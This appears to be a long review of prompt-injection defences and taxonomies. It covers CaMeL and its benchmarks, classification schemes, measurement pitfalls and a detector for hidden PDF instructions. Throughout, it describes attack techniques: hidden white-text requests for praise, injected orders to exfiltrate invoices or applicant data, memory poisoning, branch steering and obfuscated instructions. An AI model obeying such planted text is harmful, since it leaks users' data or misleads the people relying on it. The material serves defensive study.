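Models have become harder to mislead. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases against GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. They warn that the result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity. But adaptive attackers had some success against every model in the IPI Arena.

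Added defences have also performed poorly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that the defences that survive such attacks tend to rely on something the attacker can't easily change, such as a record of where each piece of text came from.

This evidence supports the NCSC article's main point that nobody should rely on the model alone to keep instructions and data apart. But it doesn't follow that an application must be as confusable as the model inside it.

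### CaMeL: limits outside the model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes the principle that once an agent in such an application has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is a prominent attempt to apply this principle. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

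Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism. Suppose the bakery's employee asks the bookkeeping assistant to email the amount due on invoice 4471 to the accountant:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program: fetch invoice 4471, extract the amount due, email the amount to the accountant.
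2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the amount, the interpreter passes the invoice's text to the reading model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a fixed form, in this case a number.
4. The interpreter stores the number with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. The planning model never receives the number.
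5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the developer's policies, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the PDF also contains a hidden instruction to email the bakery's other invoices to an outside address. Only the reading model receives that instruction, and it can't send anything. The program has no step for sending other invoices, and the supplier's text can't add one because the program was set before the model read it.

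The labels protect against a different attack, in which the program takes the correct steps but the supplier influences their details. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to the address printed on the invoice, the supplier chooses who receives the email. A policy could stop the assistant from sending the bakery's private figures to an address that came from an untrusted document.

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete program before it runs. In one of their examples, a security team's assistant is not allowed to disconnect a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL alone would detect the missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long and costly analysis. The added check rejects the program before it starts and reports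 the missing approval to the planning model so that it can try again.

#### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences on simulated banking, workplace-chat and travel tasks. In its adaptive attacks, a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, and its only feedback was whether the previous versions had worked.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack: no defence | Tasks completed without an attack: CaMeL |
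|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, and the few attacks that succeeded against it were all in the travel tasks. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injected text, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. An injection reworded to get past a filter still can't add a step to a program that CaMeL's planning model has already written.

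CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points, the largest drop of any defence on four of the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every attack without a defence, so adding CaMeL stopped only about five more of the 389 attacks, and the model completed 17 fewer of the 57 ordinary tasks. A developer might accept that trade-off for an application that makes bank transfers but not for one that finds restaurants.

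Other results are more favourable. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original evaluation. Ma and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models and three of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. On 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 21.6 points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

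Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planning model had to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file empty can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the planning model included a step for that case.

Later designs try to sacrifice less task completion. ROPE, another of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, allows a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it can be traced back to the user. On GPT-4o-mini, it completed 59.6% of tasks, against CaMeL's 26.3%, and 4.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison also designed ROPE, so other researchers need to repeat it.

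#### Requests that can't be planned in advance

Some requests tell an agent to follow steps that someone else wrote. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a certain web address. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of such cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details. The 87.5% figure comes from only 24 cases, but other models and defences mostly showed the same pattern.

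CaMeL's planning model can't write a useful program for such a list without reading it. The GitHub agent had a similar job, since an issue is a request for work. CaMeL would probably have prevented the Pac-Man attack, because looking at open issues doesn't require opening private repositories. It would also have prevented the agent from doing the work requested in a genuine bug report, unless the planning model had guessed the necessary steps.

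#### Agents that give instructions to other agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, which contained an injected instruction. A coordinating agent had the results summarised and pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

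The coordinating agent had pasted a value into the text of a command, the same mistake as in the O'Brien example. The researchers' fix resembles a parameterised query. One agent now sends another a fixed instruction and a separate set of values, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

In tests on five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with the repair. On the maintenance tasks, the repair reduced completed work by a further 3.2 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies between values, so their software may not always enforce the separation.

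### When only the content is false

Fixing a program's steps in advance doesn't ensure that its data is correct. In the bookkeeping example, the supplier's hidden text can't redirect the email, but it can make the reading model return 950 when the figure on the invoice is 590. The accountant then receives the wrong figure in an email that the employee requested. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* acknowledges this limitation, using the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can rewrite the message but can't change the recipient.

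False data can also determine which of a program's permitted steps run. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planning model wrote programs with many branches, such as one that closed a cookie notice if it appeared. An attacker could make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the program would click it and open the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies are hard to write for such agents because a click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

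*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) introduces a defence called COBRA, which sets limits on each branch in advance and checks the agent's web requests and tool calls against them. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases, or 98%. The cases came from published benchmarks, so the rate could be lower against attackers who adapt to COBRA.

These checks examine actions. Checking the content of an answer is easier when the developer knows exactly what it must not contain. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that refined its attempts to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before delivery, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The bookkeeping service could search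 its replies for a password in the same way, but it has no list of wrong totals to search for.

Developers can limit false content by restricting what the reading model may return. In another design from *Design Patterns*, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause its own misclassification but can't affect how the application treats other files.

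This restriction is much less useful in peer review, where an author wants to influence only the review of their own paper. An assistant built like CaMeL would read the paper, draft a review and display it, as the reviewer had asked, but the hidden request for praise could still have shaped the draft. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer. They propose scanning it for suspicious links and for phrases that try to override instructions, but a flattering review might contain neither.

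## Where published classification schemes put these attacks

Most published classification schemes cover a request for praise hidden in a paper, but under different names, because they classify different things. Some list risks to an application, while others list what attackers do or the programming mistakes they exploit. The label affects who has to act on a report and what they test next.

### What each scheme sorts

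Five schemes are in common use. OWASP publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications and the API Security Top 10. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques, and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses that includes the invoice example from the McKinsey case.

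| Scheme | Edition | What it sorts | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | Risks to an application that includes a model | Developers and security teams |
| OWASP API Security Top 10 | 2023 | Risks to an API | Developers of APIs |
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | Attacks, by the attacker's goal and access | People who design, assess and govern AI systems |
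| MITRE ATLAS | Updated regularly | Techniques from real attacks and demonstrations | Security analysts and testers |
| CWE | Updated regularly | Mistakes in software | Programmers and people who record flaws |

OWASP's LLM list changed the most in 2026. Respan's comparison of the editions shows that only the top two entries, Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure, kept their 2025 positions. The label LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so a security report that cites an entry also needs to give the year.

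The ranking method also changed. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners, but the 2026 edition gave the vote three quarters of the weight and a record of real incidents the rest. The project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first overall but would have fallen outside the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's project leads think this is because developers defend against it so heavily. That is plausible, but vulnerability databases mostly record faults in particular products, so a sentence that misled a model once may never get an entry. Either way, prompt injection ranks first because practitioners worry about it, not because it is recorded most often. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP learned more from the disagreements between the vote and the data than from the agreements.

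OWASP (2026) maps its LLM risks to the NIST, ATLAS and CWE schemes, so a developer can look up the technique or coding mistake that corresponds to a risk.

### The five attacks in the five schemes

The table gives the closest category for each attack. MITRE sometimes renames ATLAS techniques, so the number is a safer reference than the name.

| Attack | OWASP LLM list (2026) | OWASP API list (2023) | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | MITRE ATLAS | CWE |
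|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | None | None | None | AML.T0049 Exploit Public-Facing Application | CWE-89 Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection') |
| API vulnerability | None of its own | Several, including API1 Broken Object Level Authorization and API2 Broken Authentication | None | AML.T0049 Exploit Public-Facing Application | Several, including CWE-306 Missing Authentication for Critical Function and CWE-639 Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key |
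| Prompt leaking | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | None | Prompt extraction | AML.T0056 Extract LLM System Prompt | None of its own |
| Jailbreak | LLM01 Prompt Injection | None | Direct prompting attack | AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak | None of its own |
| Indirect prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | None | Indirect prompt injection | AML.T0051.001 LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting |

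Neither OWASP list in the table includes SQL injection of the kind found in LiteLLM. The API list had a category called Injection in 2019 but dropped it in 2023. OWASP's general list for web applications still has one, so a team that checks an LLM application only against the LLM list could miss the kind of flaw that exposed LiteLLM's keys.

API vulnerabilities are split across the most categories. Lilli's 22 open endpoints fall under Broken Authentication, while the search histories that any caller could request fall under Broken Object Level Authorization. ATLAS groups both with SQL injection in one technique, which is reasonable for describing how an attacker got in but doesn't identify what a programmer needs to repair. Respan notes that some API concerns reappear in the LLM list under Excessive Agency (models with too much power to act) and Unbounded Consumption (uncontrolled use of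 computing resources).

In 2025, OWASP's category for prompt leaking was System Prompt Leakage. The current category, Hidden Context Exposure, also covers retrieved policy documents, tool descriptions and anything else the application puts in the prompt but doesn't show the user. A leak counts as a security problem if it reveals secrets, the limits of what the application trusts, or rules that help an attacker.

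OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It covers models that act through tools and keep memories between sessions, while the LLM list covers the model as one component of an application. The Pac-Man issue on GitHub is Prompt Injection in the LLM list and Agent Goal Hijack in the agentic list. OWASP advises developers to read the two lists together.

### Two disputed boundaries

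#### Jailbreaks

The schemes also disagree on whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection. OWASP includes jailbreaks in its Prompt Injection entry. ATLAS lists jailbreaks as a separate technique but describes prompt injection as the means of achieving them. NIST avoids the question by using the wider term "direct prompting attack" for attacks by the person using the model.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, argue that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap but neither contains the other. Making a company's support chatbot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the company's instructions. Like Willison, they don't count a jailbreak as an injection if there are no application instructions to override.

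The boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injection affects what a test result means. Damianakis and Psounis classified 20 of the 24 attack templates in Agent-SafetyBench, a set of tests for agents, as jailbreaks aimed at the model's safety training. A developer who used all 24 to measure resistance to prompt injection would mostly be measuring resistance to jailbreaks.

#### SQL written by a model

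In the job marketplace that Pedro and colleagues built, a visitor's words led a model to write a harmful database command. They called this "prompt-to-SQL injection". OWASP's Improper Output Handling category covers the later part of the failure, when an application passes a model's output to another component without checking it. Akinciborg's *Why the 2025 Update Matters*, a commentary on the previous edition of OWASP's list, includes AI-written SQL among the category's examples. The category fell from fifth in 2025 to tenth in 2026, although its scope grew.

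Vulnerability databases have sometimes classified flaws in LLM applications as SQL injection. CVE-2024-23751, an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities, concerns a LlamaIndex feature that turns questions into SQL. The entry gives the example of a user asking in plain English to delete a table. The US National Vulnerability Database files it under CWE-89, the SQL injection category that also covers flaws caused by unescaped quotation marks. CWE has since added a category that fits better, CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output.

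The label CWE-89 is misleading here because it points to a parameterised query, which can't repair this kind of flaw. OWASP's categories separate the marketplace's problems more usefully:

- Prompt Injection applies if the visitor overcame a rule, such as the ban on changing data. It doesn't apply to the version with no rules, where the model did as it was asked.
- Improper Output Handling applies in both versions, because the application ran whatever SQL it received. The repair is to check each query before running it.
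- Excessive Agency also applies in both versions, because the database account could change and delete everything. One of OWASP's examples is an integration that only needs to read data but connects through an account with rights to update and delete it.

The second and third labels are the most useful to a developer because they lead to fixes that work even if attackers can still easily manipulate the model.

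### Sorting by how attackers produce the text

The general schemes treat prompt injection as one or two categories, but researchers have divided it much further. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) sorts 37 papers on attacks by how the attacker produces the text. The survey leaves out papers about jailbreaks.

In 23 of the papers, the attacks were "heuristic", meaning they relied on a person's or a model's guesses about what might work. Sixteen of these used handwritten templates, three had a language model write the text, and four used unusual encodings or file layouts. The other 14 papers used "optimisation", in which a program tries many versions and keeps the ones that work best. Six of these calculated which changes to the text would have the most effect, which needs access to the model's internal numbers. The other eight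 needed only the model's responses.

This division helps in judging what an attacker needs. A handwritten attack requires no equipment, while some optimisation methods won't work against a commercial model whose internals are secret. Wang, Li and colleagues also warn that most defences are tested only against handwritten attacks, so good results may not apply to automated ones. But the text of an attack often doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it, and the same words have the same effect on the model either way.

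The survey's main categories also scatter research on attacks against AI reviewers. The survey includes four papers on these attacks, all of which are intended to change a score. It puts one paper under handwritten templates and three under unusual encodings. A separate column for visibility lists two of the attacks as invisible to a human reader, one as blending into its context and one as visible. Someone looking for research on hidden requests for praise would therefore have to search by victim and goal.

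### PIAtlas: six ways to influence the model

PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, ignores how the attacker produced the text and looks at how the text influences the model. They began with a fixed request, such as sending meeting notes to an outside address, and asked what else an attacker could change to make the model comply. They arrived at six classes:

| Class | What the attacker changes | How it might look in a supplier's invoice |
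|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | The instruction itself | A plain order, or an order to disregard earlier ones |
| Structural Spoofing | The apparent source | Text formatted like a message from the bookkeeping service |
| Obfuscation | How easily a checker can read it | An order in code or another language |
| Social Engineering | The reason to comply | A claim that the bakery's owner has agreed |
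| Scenario Framing | The situation or the model's role | A statement that this is only a training exercise |
| Output Coercion | The form of the reply | A demand for one fixed sentence and nothing else |

The six classes describe parts of a text, so one attack can belong to several. They are divided into 34 techniques. The researchers call the classes an approximation based on current understanding of how models respond to text, and they set conditions for adding or merging classes. As a check, they compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They could place 779 of these categories in at least one class. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, and none required a seventh class. This is encouraging, although the people who designed the classes also made the comparison.

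They then had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 attack templates, and one of the researchers independently labelled 300 of them to check the results. After correction for labelling errors, obfuscation appeared in about 63% of the templates from LLMail-Inject, the email competition in which people adapted their attacks to known defences, but in only about 5% of those from fixed benchmarks. Structural spoofing was also more than twice as common in the competition. A model that does well on a typical benchmark may therefore have been tested on few of the methods people use to get past a defence. However, the competition involved a single type of application, and the sample over-represents messages that got the assistant to use its email tool.

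PIAtlas deliberately leaves out delivery, which includes how the text reaches the model and how it looks to a person. A person looking at the page would notice neither white lettering nor invisible Unicode characters, but only the Unicode characters count as Obfuscation, because they change what the model receives, while white lettering reaches it as ordinary words.

This keeps the classes tidy but has some drawbacks. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none combined more than three classes and all included Instruction Manipulation, often as a plain order. Much of the ingenuity was in delivering the order, for example by hiding it in a comment that code reviewers would not see.

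### Nine dimensions, including the user's task

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, published a taxonomy that describes each indirect prompt injection using nine questions, each with two possible answers. They included a question only if it was distinct from the others and its answer could change which defences would work.

| Dimension | Question | The two answers | Example in the bookkeeping service |
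|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Does the system treat the source as trusted? | Untrusted source or trusted source | A supplier's invoice is untrusted, but a memo from the bakery's manager may be trusted |
| Fragmentation | Does one piece of text contain the whole attack? | Single-payload or multi-payload | Two invoices each contain half of the instruction |
| Presentation visibility | Can the user see the text in the normal view? | Visible or hidden | White lettering in the margin is hidden |
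| Instruction interpretability | Could a reader understand the text once it was exposed? | Directly interpretable or transformation required | An instruction in code has to be decoded |
| Conditionality | Does the instruction wait for a stated condition? | Unconditional or conditional | It applies only if the employee asks to pay the bill |
| Agent state modification | Is it meant to change what the agent keeps for later tasks? | Non agent modifying or agent modifying | It tells the assistant to remember a rule about all future invoices |
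| Topic relation | Does it concern the subject of the user's task? | Off-topic or on-topic | A false total is on-topic, but an advertisement is off-topic |
| Intended effect | Does it change which actions the agent takes, or only their details and the answer? | Tool-selection manipulation or content-only manipulation | An extra payment changes the actions, but a false total in a summary changes only the content |
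| Original-task completion | Does the attacker want the user's task to succeed? | Task disrupting or task preserving | The accountant gets the correct report, and so does an outsider |

Several of these answers show where a defence could fail. A filter that checks documents one at a time may miss an attack split across two of them. A test that runs the agent on a dummy task won't trigger an instruction that activates only on a payment request. Deleting a malicious invoice doesn't help if the assistant has already saved a rule from it, and the assistant may later trust that rule because it comes from its own memory.

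An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot combined several of these properties. A document about Albert Einstein contained an instruction for Copilot to finish the requested summary and then ask whether it was helpful. Any positive or negative reply met the condition for storing a malicious instruction in Copilot's memory, where it could affect later conversations. Chang and colleagues therefore classify the attack as conditional and agent modifying. It was also task preserving, because the user still received a proper summary.

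#### One sentence in different settings

Suppose an invoice contains the sentence "Pay the amount due into the account below." If the bakery's employee asks the assistant for a summary, the sentence is only information to report, and the assistant would be acting without a request if it made the payment. If the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the same sentence is an instruction to follow. Following it is dangerous, however, if a fraudster has sent an imitation of the supplier's invoice with a different account number.

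The words are the same in all three situations, so a filter that reads only the words can't classify all three correctly. Chang and colleagues therefore classify the instruction together with the user's task and the system's rules on trust, tools and memory. In a similar example they give, an email asking for details of a company's planned stock-market listing may be legitimate if a colleague sent it and an attack if an outsider did. But even an email labelled as trusted may be an attack, because a colleague may be dishonest or an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account.

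A small experiment supports including this context. The researchers took 40 attacks from an existing test, all of which had failed against GPT-5.6-Luna, and had another model rewrite them to be conditional, on-topic and content-only. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded without an added defence, and one succeeded against CaMeL. The sample is too small to compare defences precisely, but the results show that a perfect score on one kind of injection may not carry over to another. The study also found gaps in what existing benchmarks cover.

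Some of the answers require judgement. Chang and colleagues label the Pac-Man attack on-topic because it stayed within the GitHub work the owner requested. In other tests, though, they treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics. By that stricter standard, reading the owner's private repositories could count as off-topic. They suggest that each application's developers define its topics more precisely, which would help within one application but could make results harder to compare across applications.

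### The hidden request for praise under each scheme

In the simplest case from the academic papers, a paper includes an instruction in white type to write a positive review. A reviewer uploads the PDF to a chatbot and requests an assessment.

| Scheme | Classification | What the classification leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list | LLM01 Prompt Injection | That the text was hidden |
| OWASP API list | None | The whole attack, because no access check failed |
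| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, as a violation of integrity | How the author hid and worded the request |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect LLM Prompt Injection, with AML.T0068 LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Whether the review changed |
| CWE | CWE-1427, as a weakness in the chatbot | The author and the paper |
| Survey by Wang, Li and colleagues | Heuristic, probably a handwritten template | The reviewer's request |
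| PIAtlas | Instruction Manipulation | The white type, which counts as delivery |
| Nine dimensions | One answer for each dimension | The persuasive method in the wording |

Respan notes that OWASP's definition of prompt injection explicitly includes text that isn't visible on the screen. The OWASP entry therefore covers both the hidden request and a visible one, without distinguishing them. ATLAS does distinguish them, because its obfuscation technique includes text in the same colour as the background, but PIAtlas places the same white type outside Obfuscation. Two studies could therefore both report results for "obfuscated" prompts without sharing any method of hiding text.

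PIAtlas separates different wordings better. A bare request for praise is Instruction Manipulation alone. Some of the prompts that Collu and colleagues wrote for their experiments would also count as Structural Spoofing, because they included markers like those that open a user's message. Others gave the model a role to play, which is Scenario Framing. These prompts raised GPT-4o's scores, while the wordings from real papers did not. Unlike the OWASP and NIST labels, the PIAtlas classes distinguish these prompts from the wordings in real papers.

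Under the nine dimensions, the request is single-payload, hidden, directly interpretable, unconditional and non agent modifying. It is on-topic because it concerns the review, content-only because the chatbot still only writes a review, and task disrupting because the reviewer wanted an honest assessment. The source label depends on the system. A reviewing tool could mark every submission as untrusted, but a general chatbot may have no such rule for a file its user uploads.

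The on-topic and content-only labels match the gap in CaMeL's protection, which restricts an agent's actions but not the content of a review.

ICML's trap would get almost the same nine answers, except that it was arguably task preserving because its phrases were neutral. None of the schemes has a category for whether the person hiding the text was authorized to do so, which was the difference that mattered most to the conference.

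## Why a study may examine only hidden instructions

Most of the experiments on AI reviewers tested one kind of attack, an instruction added to a paper. The researchers did not try to steal a conference's database, leak a chatbot's system prompt or jailbreak a model, although an application can be vulnerable to all of these. There are good reasons for this narrow scope, but each has limits.

### Reasons to narrow the question

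Zhu and colleagues set aside direct prompt injection as less relevant because a paper's author controls the PDF but not what a reviewer types into a chatbot. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) similarly assumes that the attacker can change a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file but not the extraction software, the system prompt, the model or the application. Such a study shows what an outsider could achieve just by sending a file.

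The reviewer's request still has to stay the same throughout the experiment, even though the attacker can't change it. Telling GPT-5-mini to be a harsh critic changed its scores far more than a general hidden instruction did.

A narrow scope also makes it easier to use one measure of success. A hidden request for praise succeeds if the score changes, prompt leaking succeeds if the application reveals its instructions, and SQL injection succeeds if the database returns or changes something it shouldn't. If these attacks had success rates of 30%, 80% and 5% against one application, for example, the average of 38% wouldn't describe any of them.

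Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that even two tests of the same kind of attack may not be comparable. They examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method got 392 responses to each harmful request, and a program picked the most promising one for judging, while the second got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures don't show which method is better. They compare this to testing a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate.

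An automated judge can also distort a comparison. In another of their examples, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%.

Studying only hidden instructions doesn't remove these problems. A model that barely responds to a general request for praise can still give a perfect 10 in 30% of cases when the hidden instruction is to give one, so researchers have to choose the outcome as well as the attack.

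A study may also examine only hidden instructions in order to test one component at a time. Attackers could exploit LiteLLM's faulty query whichever language model the gateway served, so finding that flaw doesn't show how a model treats a sentence in a PDF. This is a good reason to separate SQL injection from prompt injection, but a hidden-text attack itself involves two components, because software has to extract the text before the model can respond to it.

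Practical limits are another reason to examine only hidden instructions. Zhu and colleagues tested the same hidden instruction in four places in each of 1,441 papers, and that comparison alone required 5,764 reviews. GPT-5-mini gave a score of 8 to 62.7% of papers with the instruction on the first page, 61.1% with it on the last page and 59.2% with it in the middle. Differences this small would be hard to detect in a study that also varied the type of attack.

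A narrow study can also avoid harming anyone. Zhu and colleagues used published papers and reviews, so they didn't have to send manipulated papers to a working conference, and they left out the reviewers' identities. Chang and colleagues ran their experiments on benchmarks and in controlled environments, not on deployed systems. Attacking a deployed system can lead to a dispute over permission, as it did with CodeWall and Lilli. These are reasons to run a small experiment, but they don't justify drawing a broad conclusion from it.

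### Is it a "semantic" attack?

Hidden-instruction injection is a semantic attack in the sense that the model responds to what the text means. But how the text is hidden depends on the file format and the software that extracts the text, not on its meaning.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many ways to hide text in PDFs and web pages. The text can match the background, sit outside the visible page or lie underneath an image. A font can also display one character while the file stores another. Whether a model receives the hidden text depends on the program. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction program, ignored text in a PDF layer that was switched off, but ChatGPT could read it.

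Office files have even more places to put text, including speaker notes, hidden rows and image descriptions. Li tested ten widely used extraction programs and found 19 kinds of location where at least one program extracted text that a person would not normally see. In another 12, at least one program dropped text that a person would see, such as a footer.

The word "semantic" can also mislead because two researchers could use it for very different attacks. Wang and colleagues describe the attack text as invisible in 27 of the 37 attack papers in their survey. The largest group, with 11 papers, is "semantics" invisibility, in which a program searches for a string that influences the model but makes little sense to a person. A plain request in white lettering is close to the opposite, since a person who saw it would understand it.

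It is clearer to describe the two parts separately, because ordinary software can block the concealment but can't reliably stop the model from obeying.

### Separating exposure from obedience

The two parts can be written as a product:

P(success) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model obeys, given that it does)

Suppose researchers hide an instruction in 100 files (all the figures in this example are invented). The extraction software passes the instruction on from 60 files, and the model obeys it in 15. The attack succeeds in 15% of all files, but in 25% of the files whose hidden text the model received:

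0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15

Suppose a second application passes its model the text from only 20 files, and the model also obeys the instructions in 15. The overall rate is again 15%, but this model obeys 75% of the instructions it receives. Better extraction software protects the second application from most of the attacks, but its model would do badly if an attacker found another way in. A study that published only the 15% would make the two applications look equally safe.

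Keuper's results show why the two factors need separate tests. Google's Gemini website did not pass white or tiny text to the model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed an unfavourable sentence placed directly in its prompt. The way the website read PDFs protected it, since the model itself did not reject the instruction.

Multiplying factors from separate experiments is risky, however, because a model may be more likely to obey a sentence in that position than one in the middle of a paper.

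An agent may also finish its work before it reaches the instruction. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-4o-mini agents, which could take up to five turns to complete a task. The researchers varied the turn at which the agent would meet the injected instruction and ran 20 trials for each. The last two columns follow from their counts:

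| Turn with the instruction | Agent reached it | Agent obeyed | Success in all trials | Success among trials that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the later failures happened because the agent had already stopped, so the overall rates alone could suggest that the model had become very good at resisting. The paper goes further and attributes the decline after the second turn to missed instructions, not to any change in the model's resistance. The last column doesn't clearly support this, because the agent also obeyed less often when it did reach a later instruction. There were too few trials to settle the question.

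In *SearchInject* (2026), by contrast, all 104 injected texts reached the top five search results, so the models were exposed to every one. A filter then removed 83 of them. But *SearchInject* confirmed no successful attacks even without the filter, so it could not estimate how many the filter prevented. The models were small and answered only 38% to 52% of ordinary questions correctly, so some may have been unable to carry out the injected task, rather than refusing it.

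Search tools add a step to the first factor, since the software has to extract the text and then select that passage for the prompt. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in web content, specifies how the software divides pages into passages, whether it removes hidden text, and whether it retrieves three, five or ten passages. With these details, other researchers can tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the software that supplied the text.

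### CrackedPDFs: a controlled test of detection

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) studied only instructions hidden in PDFs. They wanted to know whether a detector could find such instructions before the application converted the file to plain text. They argue that the conversion discards the best evidence, because plain text doesn't record whether a sentence was white or off the page.

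The researchers began with 4,983 harmless one-page documents, which a program had built from 14 templates for invoices, memos, course handouts and similar material. From these they produced 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 contained a hidden instruction. The rest were harmless, but many shared a base document with an injected file, so a detector could not do well simply by recognising a template.

The researchers kept all versions of a document on the same side of the split between training and testing. Their main detector combines information about the PDF's structure with the extracted text. They first removed the telltale markers that their own software had added around each instruction, then trained the detector on 23,766 files and tested it on 2,919, of which 973 had hidden instructions.

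The detector found 971 of the 973 injected files and missed two. It also raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files, a rate of 4.0%. The table compares the detectors by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most injected files and raises few false alarms:

| Detector | What it examines | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main detector | PDF structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
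| Better of two trained models | PDF structure only | 0.651 |
| Handwritten rules | Fixed warning signs | 0.623 |
| PromptGuard, a ready-made filter from Meta | Extracted text only | 0.390 |

Another text-only model got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rejected the result as evidence because the model had relied on the markers and other artificial phrases. When a test is built from generated files, a detector can learn to recognise traces of the researchers' software instead of the attack.

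The main detector gave the injected file a higher score than its harmless match in all 973 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained it, its F1 fell to 0.500, as expected if the original labels carried real information.

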